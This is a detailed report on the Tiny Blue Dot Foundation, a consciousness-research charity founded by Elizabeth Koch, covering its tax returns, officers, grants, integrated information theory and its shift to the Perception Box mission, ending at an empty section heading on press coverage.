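# Tiny Blue Dot Foundation: founding, leadership, mission and history

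## Founding and first years, 2014 to 2019

The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation is a private charity in West Hollywood, California, that pays scientists to study consciousness and perception. Elizabeth R. Koch, a writer and publisher, founded it in 2014, and it files its taxes under the name Tiny Blue Dot Inc. The foundation's *About Us* page gives its present mission as developing techniques to modify the "Perception Box", Koch's trademarked metaphor for the beliefs through which a person sees the world. In 2024 the foundation gave away $7.2 million in 24 grants and held $79.2 million in assets, according to *Tiny Blue Dot Inc*, a profile in Grantable's database of grantmakers.

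### Private foundations and Form 990-PF

Tiny Blue Dot is a private foundation, which in US tax law is a charity that usually gets its money from one person or family, whereas a public charity raises it from many donors. Like most private foundations, it makes grants to other organisations and runs no laboratories or clinics of its own. Gifts to a private foundation are tax-deductible, and in exchange the foundation must pay out at least about 5% of its investment assets each year.

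Tiny Blue Dot's *Return of Private Foundation* (2023), which covers 2022, shows how its minimum payout is calculated. The foundation started from average assets of $98.6 million, set aside 1.5% as working cash and took 5% of the remaining $97.1 million, which came to $4.86 million. After subtracting $91,500 of tax on its investment income, it had to pay out $4.76 million. It reported qualifying payments of $11.6 million. A foundation that pays more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years. The same return lists excesses of $1.2 million from 2017, $1.3 million from 2018 and $5.2 million from 2019, so the foundation had paid well over the legal minimum in those years.

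Anyone can inspect the return, Form 990-PF. A foundation uses it to report its income, spending, assets and debts, the pay and weekly hours of each officer, its highest-paid contractors, and every grant, with its recipient, amount and a brief statement of its purpose. The foundation must also name any manager who has given more than 2% of all the contributions it has received. The form does not include the directors' reasons for choosing one project over another or the results of the research.

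The information also arrives late. The foundation submitted its 2016 return on 10 November 2017 (Tiny Blue Dot, 2017), and the tax authority received the 2019 return in June 2021, according to *Tiny Blue Dot*, a profile by Cause IQ, a company that tracks nonprofits. The handiest source for yearly figures is *Tiny Blue Dot Inc*, a page by the news organisation ProPublica that lists the main numbers from every return from 2014 to 2023.

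### The science of consciousness

The foundation funds work on consciousness, an old philosophical problem that neuroscientists took up in earnest in the late twentieth century. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes the problem as how the brain, a lump of matter, generates subjective states such as nostalgia or anticipation. One research programme approaches this problem by looking for the brain activity that accompanies a given experience. The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (no relation to Elizabeth) spent years searching for this activity, which they called the "neural correlate of consciousness" (Zimmer, 2023).

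When a brain injury leaves a patient unresponsive, doctors and family may have to decide within days whether to end life support. In the Allen Institute's *Exploring the Mind's Mysteries with Christof Koch*, the neuroscientist says that up to 20% of such patients are conscious but cannot signal it. Researchers have built a prototype test that is about as close as the field has come to measuring consciousness at the bedside. It sends a brief pulse into the brain and calculates a number for how complex the electrical response is. The pulse tends to set off activity that spreads and differs from region to region in a conscious brain, and a simpler response in an unconscious one.

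Other work called "consciousness research" is less concrete. The Science of Consciousness conference, which has run since 1994, also covers quantum physics, cosmology, meditation and machine consciousness, according to the University of Arizona's *ASTROBIOLOGY and Consciousness Research* (2025). Because the field is so broad, a donor's choice of grants matters more than the decision to fund consciousness research.

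### Elizabeth Koch

Koch came to the subject from literature, with a degree in English from Princeton and a master's in fiction from Syracuse University, where the novelist George Saunders advised her and she won the Joyce Carol Oates Prize for short fiction. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Elizabeth R. Koch* credits her with helping to found organisations in publishing, media, neuroscience and "transformational experiences". These include the publishing company Catapult and Unlikely Collaborators, through which she promotes the Perception Box to the public.

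She explains her funding of research in terms of that idea. "We all live inside an invisible but ever-present mental box", she says in the foundation's biography of her. She says people build the box out of their beliefs, and that it can distort reality and leave them isolated and fearful. According to the biography, all her companies and activities aim to make people aware of the box. When Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2022) announced its first open call for research on the Perception Box, Koch said the ultimate aim of the work was to improve the well-being and health of as many people as possible. On its team page for the *Tiny Blue Dot Summit 2024*, the foundation says she turned a "personal mission" into a movement.

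Koch says she started the foundation because she wants people to suffer less and expects neuroscience to supply the tools. But the versions of this account that can be dated are from 2022 or later, when she was already promoting the Perception Box, so they can't be taken as a record of what she had in mind in 2014.

### When it began, and who began it

The founding year of 2014 is fairly secure, because the foundation's first return covers that calendar year. Siviq's *Tiny Blue Dot Inc*, another compilation of nonprofit filings, lists revenue of $1, no expenses and assets of $1. Most charities that small need only send the tax authority a short electronic notice, but a private foundation has to file Form 990-PF whatever its size, which is why a return exists.

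*Tiny Blue Dot Inc*, a profile from the grant-search service Granted AI, also dates the official ruling on the foundation's tax status to 2014. That date agrees with the first return and with Cause IQ, which gives 2014 as the year of formation. Granted AI is not a careful source, however. It reports 28 grants worth $72.3 million for 2022, double the 14 grants and $36.1 million in the foundation's own return, so it evidently counted that year twice.

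Neither service gives a day or a month. The 1 January date on the first return is only the start of the tax year. The place of incorporation is also unconfirmed. In its 2022 return, the foundation listed California and Delaware as the states it reports to or is registered with. Delaware is a reasonable guess because many American corporations are incorporated there, but confirming it would require the certificate of incorporation.

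The foundation has been inconsistent about who founded it. In its October 2022 release it called Koch "the Founder", as it does in its biography of her and on the 2024 summit page. In July 2024, when it announced a round of twelve grants, it called her "the Co-Founder". In another release, Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2025) wrote that Koch has "founded and co-founded" a number of organisations, including Tiny Blue Dot, but did not specify which she founded and which she co-founded.

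Neither the foundation's biography of Elizabeth Koch nor the 2022 release names a co-founder, and the officer lists don't suggest an obvious candidate. ProPublica shows no officers for 2014 and only Elizabeth Koch for 2015 and 2016. Dean Jargo joined her as an unpaid vice president in 2017. Christof Koch, the best-known figure now attached to the foundation, became its chief scientist around the start of the pandemic, according to ARC-Cogitate's *Christof Koch*, and first appears among the officers in 2021, too late to have been a founder in 2014. The most likely explanation is loose wording in 2024, perhaps carried over from descriptions of Elizabeth Koch's other ventures. Someone may have helped her set up the foundation without taking a formal post, but the only evidence for this is the prefix "co-".

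### The early aim

The foundation's original purpose is usually described with the phrase "seeks to understand and measure the quantity and quality of consciousness". Quantity means how conscious someone is, such as a patient who cannot respond, and quality means what the experience is like. The pairing fits integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a causally unified whole. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, sits on the foundation's advisory board.

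The earliest dated use of the phrase about measuring is in the release of 5 October 2022, eight years after the founding. The biography of Koch contains the same sentence but is undated. The 2022 release ends with a different statement of purpose, which describes the mission as developing ways to modify the Perception Box, so both descriptions were in use at that time. The measuring language may well be older, since it seems out of place in an announcement about something else, as inherited wording often does, but this evidence does not establish it as the foundation's aim in 2014.

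There is very little other evidence about the first years. Tax databases list the foundation under "Human Services", a category associated more with family support and poverty relief than with neuroscience. I would put almost no weight on this classification, because such codes are rough and a new charity with no programme could easily be given an unsuitable one.

### Money and grantees, 2015 to 2019

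The accounts say more than the mission statements do. The table gives the main figures from ProPublica for the foundation's first six returns.

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses | Charitable payments | Owed at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2015 | $3,000,000 | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| 2016 | $0 | $3,155,646 | $1,020,531 | $2,135,115 |
| 2017 | $1,500,000 | $126,788 | $1,265,030 | $996,821 |
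| 2018 | $26,892,000 | $7,432,787 | $1,857,631 | $6,571,978 |
| 2019 | $10,000,000 | $882,195 | $7,326,279 | $1 |

The foundation received $41.4 million in contributions over the period, nearly nine-tenths of it in 2018 and 2019. In its 2022 return, it named Elizabeth Koch as the only manager who had given more than 2% of its total contributions. That makes her a substantial donor, but it does not establish that she gave all of the money or how much she gave in any particular year.

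The foundation's expenses look erratic because the form reports spending in two ways. Under the accrual method, which Tiny Blue Dot used in its 2023 return, a foundation records an expense when it takes on the obligation. The column for charitable payments includes only cash paid. In 2016 the foundation recorded expenses of $3,155,646 and paid out $1,020,531. The difference of $2,135,115 is exactly what it owed at the end of the year.

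The foundation probably promised grants in 2016, recorded the full amount at once and paid the rest later. This would also explain why it ended the year owing $155,676 more than its assets of almost $2 million. The main evidence is that the gap between the two columns matches the debt. The gap alone would not be enough, because a similar one in 2022 arose mainly from a $25 million grant to a related foundation that did not count towards the charitable payments. Ordinary unpaid bills are an unlikely explanation for the debt, since the foundation's entire running costs were only $771,426 in 2021, when it was far larger, according to Intellispect's *Tiny Blue Dot Inc*.

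In 2017 the foundation recorded few new expenses but paid out $1.27 million, and its debts fell by more than half. In 2018 it took on much larger commitments, and in 2019 it paid out $7.3 million and cleared those commitments. From 2016 to 2019, expenses totaled $11.6 million and charitable payments totaled $11.5 million, so the differences between them in individual years were almost entirely due to timing.

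The grant recipients for 2016 to 2019 are harder to identify because the published summaries of the foundation's returns give only totals. The names should be in the returns' grant schedules. The only payees named for the period are two contractors, Alexander Bystritsky ($125,000) and Niccolo Reggente ($60,000), who were paid for services and were not grantees. Intellispect lists both under the date 30 December 2019 without describing their work. The earliest grant recipient that Granted AI names is the University of Wisconsin Foundation, which received $2.5 million in 2020 for a purpose listed only as "research".

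## Leadership, staff and consciousness research from 2020

In 2020 the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation received $75 million, nearly twice what it had taken in over its first six years. Its assets rose from $30.2 million to $96.3 million by the end of the year. According to ProPublica, it received no contributions in 2021 or 2022, so it paid for those years' grants from this money, earlier savings and investment gains.

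ProPublica's summary lists the $75 million but doesn't name the donor. Elizabeth Koch is the most likely donor, because the sum made up almost two-thirds of all the money the foundation had received by the end of 2022 and she is the only large donor among its managers. A relative or company with no post at the foundation could still have given part of it. Grantable lists two later gifts of $5 million, in 2023 and 2024, from Unlikely Giving Inc, whose name suggests a link to Koch's Unlikely Collaborators group.

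The foundation's grants grew immediately, to seven totaling $8.3 million in 2020 and nine totaling $11.1 million in 2021. In a single year, it nearly matched what it had paid out over the previous four.

### The change of president

In the return for 2020, Elizabeth Koch was president, director, secretary and treasurer. The only other officer was Dean Jargo, the vice president. A year later, Christof Koch was president and she remained only as a director. In 2022 he also became chairman. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation confirms that the two Kochs "are not related".

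Christof Koch earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Tübingen, then spent about 25 years at the California Institute of Technology, where he ran a laboratory on the physical basis of computation in the brain. He later became president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, which grew to more than 300 staff. According to ARC-Cogitate, he gave up the presidency when he joined the foundation but stayed at the institute to lead its MindScope programme, which studies how the cells of the cortex give rise to behaviour and consciousness. As the foundation's chief scientist, his job is to develop and carry out its scientific strategy, according to Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Christof Koch, Ph.D*. He was still at both organisations in September 2025, when Huberman Lab's podcast episode *How to Expand Your Consciousness* introduced him as an investigator at the Allen Institute and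 chief scientist at Tiny Blue Dot.

The new titles put a working neuroscientist in charge of the research, but it is less clear that they also gave him control of the foundation. Its returns for 2022 and 2023 list only two directors, Christof Koch and Elizabeth Koch, who founded it and is a major donor.

### Officers and staff

The organisation is small for its wealth. According to Tiny Blue Dot Inc's 2022 return, Christof Koch worked an average of 10 hours a week for $103,299 (roughly $200 an hour), plus $27,271 in benefits. His pay rose to $111,604 in 2023 and about $120,000 in 2024 for the same hours.

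The other officers take no pay. Lisa Gregorian, the vice president, and Zach Goren, the treasurer, were first listed in 2021, and Goren also became secretary in 2022. Jargo was last listed in 2021. Gregorian, Goren and Elizabeth Koch each reported working one hour a week in 2022 and three in 2023, when the four officers' combined total was 19 hours a week, about half of one full-time job. The 2024 return, the latest that Grantable covers, lists the same four people in the same posts.

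Programme staff handle the day-to-day work. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's team page lists a programme manager, Zeinab Barati, who supports the funded projects, and a scientific project manager, Rebecca Scott. However, the line for non-officer salaries is blank on the 2022 return, and no employee other than the officers earned more than $50,000 in 2022 or 2023. Either the programme staff arrived later or another organisation paid them.

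The Allen Institute, the president's other employer, may have supplied much of the foundation's workforce. The foundation paid it $241,785 for consulting in 2022 and $442,665 in 2023, according to the 2022 return and Siviq's copy of the 2023 return. The forms list the service only as "consulting", so it is a guess that the fees covered staff time.

In 2023 the foundation paid $113,982 for consulting to Dawid Potgieter Limited, a British company that had earned $75,000 for web design the year before. It also paid $67,942 to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises peer review for research funders, probably in connection with the foundation's first open call for proposals.

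All this has made the foundation more expensive to run. Its operating and administrative costs, including taxes, rose from $686,851 in 2022 to $1.29 million in 2023. Subtracting grants from total expenses gives about $1.58 million for 2024.

### Santa Monica, West Hollywood and Wichita

In its 2022 return, the foundation listed an office at 100 Wilshire Boulevard in Santa Monica, a few blocks from the Unlikely Collaborators Foundation at number 631. An entity named only as "The Company" kept Tiny Blue Dot's books in Wichita, Kansas, and all four officers used the same Wichita post office box. The industrial group led by Elizabeth Koch's father, Charles Koch, is based in Wichita, so the addresses there are probably those of a family office.

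The foundation's 2023 return marks a change of address. It lists the foundation, its officers and its books at 8605 Santa Monica Boulevard in West Hollywood, followed by a five-digit number that looks like a mailbox number. The telephone number still has the Wichita area code, and the accountants who prepared the return work in Wichita.

West Hollywood appears to be the foundation's legal and postal address, while its staff probably work in Santa Monica. The foundation reported $128,935 in occupancy costs for 2023, up from $102,815, which is far more than a mailbox should cost. Its *Full Proposal Instructions* for projects starting in 2026 also require applicants to budget for three annual trips to a grantees' meeting in Santa Monica.

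### The advisers

Three scientists sit on the advisory board, including Giulio Tononi and Hartmut Neven. Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, holds chairs in consciousness science and sleep medicine at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and directs its Institute for Sleep and Consciousness. Neven, a vice president of engineering at Google, founded and manages the company's quantum artificial intelligence laboratory. None of the foundation's 2022 grants went to quantum computing, his field.

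Alexander Bystritsky is an emeritus professor of psychiatry at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he ran an anxiety programme for more than 30 years. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Alexander Bystritsky, M.D., Ph.D* credits him with inventing a form of low-intensity focused ultrasound, which stimulates the brain with sound waves from outside the skull. He is also chief executive of Brainsonix, a company in that field, and president of the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in Santa Monica. The foundation also calls him "executive emeritus". Its returns never list him as an officer, but the title and his $125,000 contractor's fee in 2019 suggest that he once helped run it.

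### Integrated information theory

Tononi's theory, which he first published in 2004 and has revised several times, gives a precise meaning to the foundation's early aim of measuring the "quantity and quality" of consciousness. Tononi starts from experience and looks for features that every experience has, whereas many theories start from the brain and propose which of its activities produce experience. He holds that every experience exists for the person who has it, is specific, has limits and has some inner structure. Each experience is also a whole, so someone who looks at a red ball experiences its redness and roundness together.

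He then asks what a physical system would need in order to share those features. In his view, a physical thing exists only to the extent that it affects something and is affected by something, so he turns each feature into a condition on the system's causes and effects.

Two switches can illustrate the condition that gives the theory its name. At every tick of a clock, each switch copies the state the other had one tick earlier. If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will be off and B will be on, with probability 1. If the connection from A to B is cut by replacing its signal with random noise, B will be on only half the time, so the probability of that next state falls to ½. The loss is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. The loss is also 1 bit if the calculation is run backwards, to the state the pair must have come from, or if the other connection is cut instead. The pair therefore has 1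 bit of integrated information. If each switch had copied its own last state, cutting the connections between them would change nothing, and the integrated information would be zero.

To measure the unity of a larger system in Tononi's theory, one tries every way of cutting it and uses the cut that does the least damage, after adjusting for the size of the cut. One then repeats this for every possible group of elements. Only a group that scores higher than all the groups overlapping it counts as conscious. Supporters use this to explain why people can stay conscious after losing much of the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Its circuits work largely in parallel, like the switches that copy only themselves, whereas the cortex has dense connections in both directions.

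The last step concerns the inside of the winning group, where each element and each combination of elements has its own causes and effects. These overlap and together form a structure. The sum of the integrated information of all the structure's components, written Φ (the Greek letter phi), is the quantity of consciousness, and the structure's shape is the quality. On this account, seeing red differs from hearing a tone because the two structures have different shapes.

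So the foundation's phrase could summarise the theory, though the foundation may have meant it only in the looser, everyday sense. Quartz's *Here's why Elizabeth Koch, the daughter of a GOP megadonor, chose science* describes the aim as "to understand the nature of consciousness and its place in nature" and doesn't mention measurement. But Christof Koch is a prominent supporter of the theory, and the programme of a 2024 conference at the University of Arizona (2024) lists him under both the foundation's name and the Allen Institute's for a three-hour evening symposium on it.

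The theory is hard to use for measurement because the number of ways to divide a system grows so quickly with its size. There are 511 ways to divide 10 elements into two groups, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100. A brain has tens of billions of neurons. Nobody can calculate Φ for a person, so researchers use substitutes such as the bedside pulse test. The test may help a doctor judge whether a patient is conscious, but its single number doesn't describe what the experience is like, so researchers are still far from achieving the half of the aim that concerns quality.

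### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They were responding to publicity about an experiment that had tested it against a rival, global workspace theory, which holds that a brain becomes conscious of something by broadcasting it widely. The signatories argued that the experiment had tested predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, but not the theory's central claims. They also objected to the theory's implication that a suitably wired grid of logic gates would count as conscious even if it was doing nothing.

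Some researchers who doubt the theory thought the label went too far. In 2025 Tononi, Christof Koch and colleagues replied in Nature Neuroscience that the dispute was between two paradigms. They argued that their critics assume consciousness is a matter of computation, while integrated information theory starts from experience itself.

The critics have a good point about the central claim. If nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, nobody can directly test whether an experience matches the structure that Tononi describes. The charge of pseudoscience is harder to defend, because the theory helped to inspire the pulse test, which could have failed when researchers tried it on sleeping and anaesthetised people. The test's success only weakly supports the theory, though, because supporters of global workspace theory would also expect a conscious brain to give a widespread and varied response.

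### Thirteen grants in 2022

The foundation's grants in 2022 went well beyond this one theory. Besides $25 million to the Unlikely Collaborators Foundation, it made 13 grants totaling $11,136,033. The table groups these 13 grants by main subject, based on the purposes listed in the return.

| Subject | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis and detection of consciousness | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Physical substrate of consciousness; also meditation, brain stimulation and psilocybin | $2,488,028 |
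| | Allen Institute | Neural basis of consciousness; effects of psychedelics on the brain | $1,034,198 |
| | UCLA | Detecting consciousness after brain injury, and restoring it with focused ultrasound | $967,327 |
| | Massachusetts General Hospital | Neural correlates in patients with disorders of consciousness | $696,534 |
| | Medical University of South Carolina | Detecting consciousness with magnetic pulses; focused ultrasound for anxiety | $345,496 |
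| | University of Milan | Neural correlates and detection in the same kind of patients | $264,537 |
| Psychedelic treatments | Usona Institute | Psilocybin and 5-MeO-DMT for mental disorders | $3,050,000 |
| | Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies | Psychotherapy with MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder | $1,100,000 |
| | University of Zurich Psychiatric Hospital | Effects of psychedelics on social behaviour | $91,924 |
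| Meditation and anxiety | Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | Deepening meditation with ultrasound and feedback from brain imaging | $647,659 |
| | Brown University | Brain mechanisms and treatment of anxiety | $262,530 |
| Other | Floresta Project | Research and retreat centre for traditional Amazonian medicine | $182,800 |
| | University of Arizona Foundation | A consciousness conference | $5,000 |

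On this grouping, work on the basis and detection of consciousness received $5.8 million, or 52% of the total. Psychedelic treatments received 38%, meditation and anxiety 8%, and the remaining two grants less than 2%. The 52% is an overestimate because the Wisconsin, Allen and South Carolina grants, which it includes, also paid for work on psychedelics, meditation or anxiety, and the return does not divide the sums. The three grants devoted entirely to patients with disorders of consciousness, to UCLA, Massachusetts General and Milan, came to $1.9 million, or 17%. The true share for understanding and detecting consciousness is therefore between 17% and 52%.

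The largest recipient, Usona, develops drugs. It works on psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", and 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting psychedelic. In the grant's stated purpose, the foundation calls these "consciousness-expanding medicines", and it uses similar wording in the Wisconsin and Floresta entries. The wording describes changing people's experience rather than measuring it, and the foundation was already funding such work in the year it announced its first call for research on the Perception Box.

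The foundation's follow-up on spending could be light. US law requires private foundations to monitor certain grants, including the one to Zurich. By the end of 2023, the hospital had reported spending the full $91,924. The foundation said in its tax return that it had no reason to doubt the report and had not checked it independently.

### Grants to advisers' institutions

Several recipients had links to the people who ran or advised the foundation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Tononi works, received 22% of the money. The grant's stated purpose includes the "physical substrate of consciousness", a standard term in his theory, so some of the grant probably supported research on it. The rest of the stated purpose concerns other projects, and the return names no researchers, so it would be wrong to count the whole $2.5 million as Tononi's.

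Bystritsky's tie is closer because he heads the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, which received $647,659 in 2022 and $641,127 in 2023. The grants to UCLA and South Carolina also included work on focused ultrasound. Grants that included such work, including the institute's, totaled $1.96 million in 2022. It is not stated whether any of these projects used Brainsonix equipment.

The Allen Institute is the most direct case, because Christof Koch was an officer of the foundation and not just an adviser. The institute received $1.28 million in 2022, including its consulting fee. In a field this small, a funder that wants good advice will often support its advisers' colleagues, so it is important to know who takes part in each decision.

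In the return, the foundation entered "none" in the relationship column for all three recipients. That column applies only to recipients who are individuals, so the entry does not rule out the ties described here. The foundation also wrote "officer/director overlap" beside the grant to Unlikely Collaborators. Elsewhere, it answered yes to questions about paying insiders and exchanging property and services with them, and stated that all such dealings fell within the legal exceptions.

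The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy. The closest equivalent is in its guidance for open-call applicants, where it explains that a panel of advisers helps screen the initial letters and that three paid reviewers "not associated with TBD" generally assess the full proposals without seeing who wrote them. The foundation does not specify whether an adviser must step aside when a colleague applies. There is also no sign that this procedure covered the 2022 grants, since the foundation announced its first open call only in October of that year.

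## The change of mission to the Perception Box

In October 2022, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation announced that it would pay for research on the Perception Box. The foundation has since come to describe itself in terms of this idea instead of measuring consciousness. Elizabeth Koch's Unlikely Collaborators group promotes the same idea, and the foundation gave $25 million to part of that group in 2022.

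### The box and its walls

Elizabeth Koch says people build the Perception Box from their beliefs, and she wants to help them overcome limiting beliefs by asking "sometimes contradictory but always consequential questions". In its call for projects starting in 2025, Tiny Blue Dot Foundation adds that genes and upbringing also shape the box. Its walls are always there, but they can expand in states such as awe, wonder and curiosity, and contract with anxiety, fear or anger.

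Suppose a woman texts a friend and hears nothing all day. If her walls are contracted, she decides that the friend is angry, searches their last conversation for what she did wrong, and sends a curt second message. If her walls are expanded, she still notices the silence but can think of other reasons, such as a busy day or a dead phone. In Big Think's *One neuroscientist's deep dive into perception and reality*, Christof Koch says people whose walls have expanded interpret events differently, become more curious and believe they can make a difference.

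*Perception Box*, the foundation's longest account of the idea, also uses the term in a much broader sense, in which every conscious creature lives in a box because it can experience only what its nervous system permits. But a person's inability to see ultraviolet light is a different kind of limit from her belief that a friend is angry, since therapy might change the belief but not her eyesight. The foundation calls the walls "unbreakable" and also wants to expand them, which makes sense only if the two meanings are separate. Its mission depends on the narrower meaning, which covers limits like the mistaken belief about a friend.

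### The scientific ideas

The call for proposals refers researchers to a programme statement, "Expanding the Walls of Our Perception Box". *Perception Box* appears to be a version of that statement, since it ends with a list of research the foundation would like to see. It draws on statistics, neuroscience and psychology.

It takes the word "priors" from statistics, where it means what someone believes before new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the weight a prior should have. Suppose the friend goes a whole day without answering 90% of the time when she is angry and 30% of the time when she is not. If the woman starts with a 10% suspicion of anger, the silence should raise it to (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 25%. If she starts at 50%, the same calculation gives 75%. The same silence leads to opposite conclusions, and in these terms expanding the box means changing the starting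 figure. A lower figure isn't always better, because someone whose friends really do keep falling out with her has good reason to start at 50%. The foundation accepts that people could not survive without learnt biases.

According to the statement, the box's borders follow from the organisation of the "physical substrate of consciousness", the neurons that produce experience. Connections between neurons sprout in the first year or two of life, the brain then prunes them, and learning keeps adjusting them into old age. An intervention could therefore, in principle, change the connections that support a habit of thought. The foundation's biography of Christof Koch likewise describes his job as finding out how this substrate constrains perception and developing techniques to loosen the constraints.

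In the statement, the foundation also claims that ruminating, self-absorbed states come with "a reduction of consciousness", however awake the person is. This would connect the new mission to the earlier interest in the quantity of consciousness, but the foundation offers no evidence for it. A panic attack, for example, can be extremely vivid. Integrated information theory can't be used to test the claim, because nobody can calculate its measure, Φ, for a brain.

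The statement's psychology is more familiar. It lists habits such as catastrophising, labelling people, jumping to conclusions and treating emotions as facts, most of which cognitive behavioural therapists already teach patients to recognise as "cognitive distortions". The foundation acknowledges that therapy, education and storytelling can help, but slowly. It is more interested in "transformative experiences", which vividly show people that their own minds construct what they perceive. It says most of these involve a weaker sense of self. Its examples include meditation, breathing exercises, vigorous exercise and electrical stimulation through the scalp. It also asks for practices suited to children and teenagers, whose surroundings are changing quickly because of social media and AI.

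### From measuring to modifying

The foundation's current mission is to develop techniques for modifying the Perception Box that are "safe, effective, reliable, measurable, widely accessible, and easy to use". A reliable technique would work consistently across people and occasions, and a measurable one would have effects that researchers can record.

The last two requirements are the most restrictive. Psilocybin sessions need trained supervision and are illegal in most places, while focused ultrasound needs a machine and an operator. A breathing exercise is easy to use and nearly free, but researchers would have to show that its effect is large enough to matter. A technique that met all six requirements would probably look more like a school lesson or a phone app than a hospital treatment. The foundation sets no threshold for any of the six, and "effective" has no clear meaning until someone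 decides how to tell that a Perception Box has expanded.

| | Early aim | Current mission |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Quantity and quality of consciousness | The beliefs and habits through which people see themselves and others |
| Method | Understand and measure | Develop techniques, then measure what they do |
| Beneficiary | None named | As many people everywhere as possible |

Measurement used to be the goal, and is now a way to check whether a technique works. The likely beneficiaries have also changed. Better measures of consciousness would first help a small number of patients with severe brain injuries, who cannot do a breathing exercise or report feeling more curious. The new mission is aimed mainly at people who are awake and able to take part.

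The foundation probably adopted the new mission between early 2021 and October 2022. The name Perception Box was in use by March 2021, when the first trademark applications for it were filed, and according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people, Koch started Unlikely Collaborators that year. Both wordings appear in the release of 5 October 2022.

The foundation kept its old aim for longer. In its September 2025 release, it reused the sentence about understanding and measuring but replaced "the quantity and quality of consciousness" with "the operations of Perception Box". It also placed itself "under the banner of Unlikely Collaborators", a phrase that was not in the 2022 version.

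### The $25 million grant

Unlikely Collaborators is at least two organisations. One is the Unlikely Collaborators Foundation, a private foundation like Tiny Blue Dot. In 2022 Tiny Blue Dot gave it $25 million, more than twice the value of its other 13 grants that year combined and nearly a quarter of its assets in January. Tiny Blue Dot Inc gave the purpose as "general operating support" and disclosed the "officer/director overlap" between the two.

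The recipient had few operations to support. Cause IQ's *Unlikely Collaborators Foundation* lists expenses of $235,020 for 2022 and assets of $34.8 million at the end of that year. The foundation's grants that year included $50,000 for yoga in prisons and $50,000 for a prison radio programme. Grantable's *Unlikely Collaborators Foundation* lists assets of $37.0 million two years later, after spending of $4.5 million since 2022. In effect, the grant endowed a second foundation. The same money would have paid for almost three and a half years of grants at Tiny Blue Dot's 2024 rate of giving.

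The other organisation is Unlikely Collaborators Inc, a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare organisation". It is exempt from tax, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. It can lobby and take some part in politics, and it is not subject to the 5% payout rule. Tiny Blue Dot's 2022 return lists "Unlikely Collab Inc", almost certainly the same body, as a related 501(c)(4) with common officers and directors. In 2024 Unlikely Collaborators had three directors, chaired by Elizabeth Koch, all of whom were also officers of Tiny Blue Dot.

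Unlikely Collaborators held $151.1 million at the end of 2024, nearly twice Tiny Blue Dot's assets, according to Grantable's *Unlikely Collaborators Inc*. It uses the Perception Box to help people "untangle the stories holding them back". Its biggest grant that year went to The Moth, which stages live storytelling.

### Unlikely Giving

Most of the group's money comes from a third organisation, Unlikely Giving Inc, which is also a 501(c)(4). Siviq's *Unlikely Giving Inc* gives the organisation's mission as supporting organisations that help people understand "the nature of their perception box". Unlikely Giving was formed in 2018, had no employees in 2024 and ended that year with $329.4 million. Kindora's *Unlikely Giving* lists its grants one year late, so the table moves them back a year to match the tax returns.

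| Recipient | Legal form | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely Collaborators Inc | 501(c)(4) | $50 million | $55 million | $50 million |
| Unlikely Collaborators Foundation | Private foundation | $10 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Tiny Blue Dot Inc | Private foundation | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |

Unlikely Giving paid out $60 million in each of the three years, all of it for general support. Tiny Blue Dot received $10 million of the $180 million total, or about 6%. It had given the Unlikely Collaborators Foundation $25 million in 2022, so over the three years it gave the group $15 million more than it received.

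Unlikely Giving does not disclose its donors. It has the same Wichita post office box and telephone number that Tiny Blue Dot used in 2022. KochDocs' *Charles Koch's Nonprofits 2019 IRS 990 Tax Filings* (2020) lists Brian Menkes, who signed Unlikely Giving's 2024 return as president, as a contact at Koch Companies Public Sector, part of the family's industrial group. These details connect its administration with the Koch family's business, but they don't show who supplied the money or that Elizabeth Koch controls Unlikely Giving. Its only director in 2024 was Tobias Teal, and a single unnamed member can elect and remove directors.

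### Who owns the name

In its October 2022 release, the foundation described Perception Box as a trademark of "Unlikely Collaborators & Elizabeth R. Koch". Gleanmark's *Unlikely Collaborators, Inc* lists three applications for the name, dated 2 March 2021. The US trademark office registered it for printed books and workbooks and for downloadable publications in February 2024, while the application for workshops and seminars was abandoned. Gleanmark lists a company's former marks as well as its current ones, and the tax returns of Unlikely Collaborators Inc begin only in 2022, so someone else may have filed the applications.

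Stellar Flywheel, a limited liability company in Santa Monica, was probably an earlier owner of the Perception Box trademark. The owners of such companies often don't appear in public records. TrademarkDir's *Stellar Flywheel, LLC* lists four US trademarks for the company, two registered and one pending. The three applications from 2021 and another from April 2025 match that count, so the company may have existed mainly to hold the Perception Box name. TrademarkDir's *Perception Box* lists it beside Unlikely Collaborators, Inc. on the 2025 application and dates a change of ownership to 1 December 2025. The nonprofit had filed four more applications in its own name that November, so Stellar Flywheel probably transferred the mark to it.

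It is unclear who owns Stellar Flywheel, which matters because the name has commercial uses. The 2025 applications cover board games, puzzles, pens, video games, coaching and leadership training. In May 2026 the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/021* (2026) published an application for podcasts, e-books and games. Research that made the Perception Box more credible could also make these products easier to sell. But a trademark doesn't prevent scientists from testing the idea or publishing results that contradict it.

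### Press coverage and criticism

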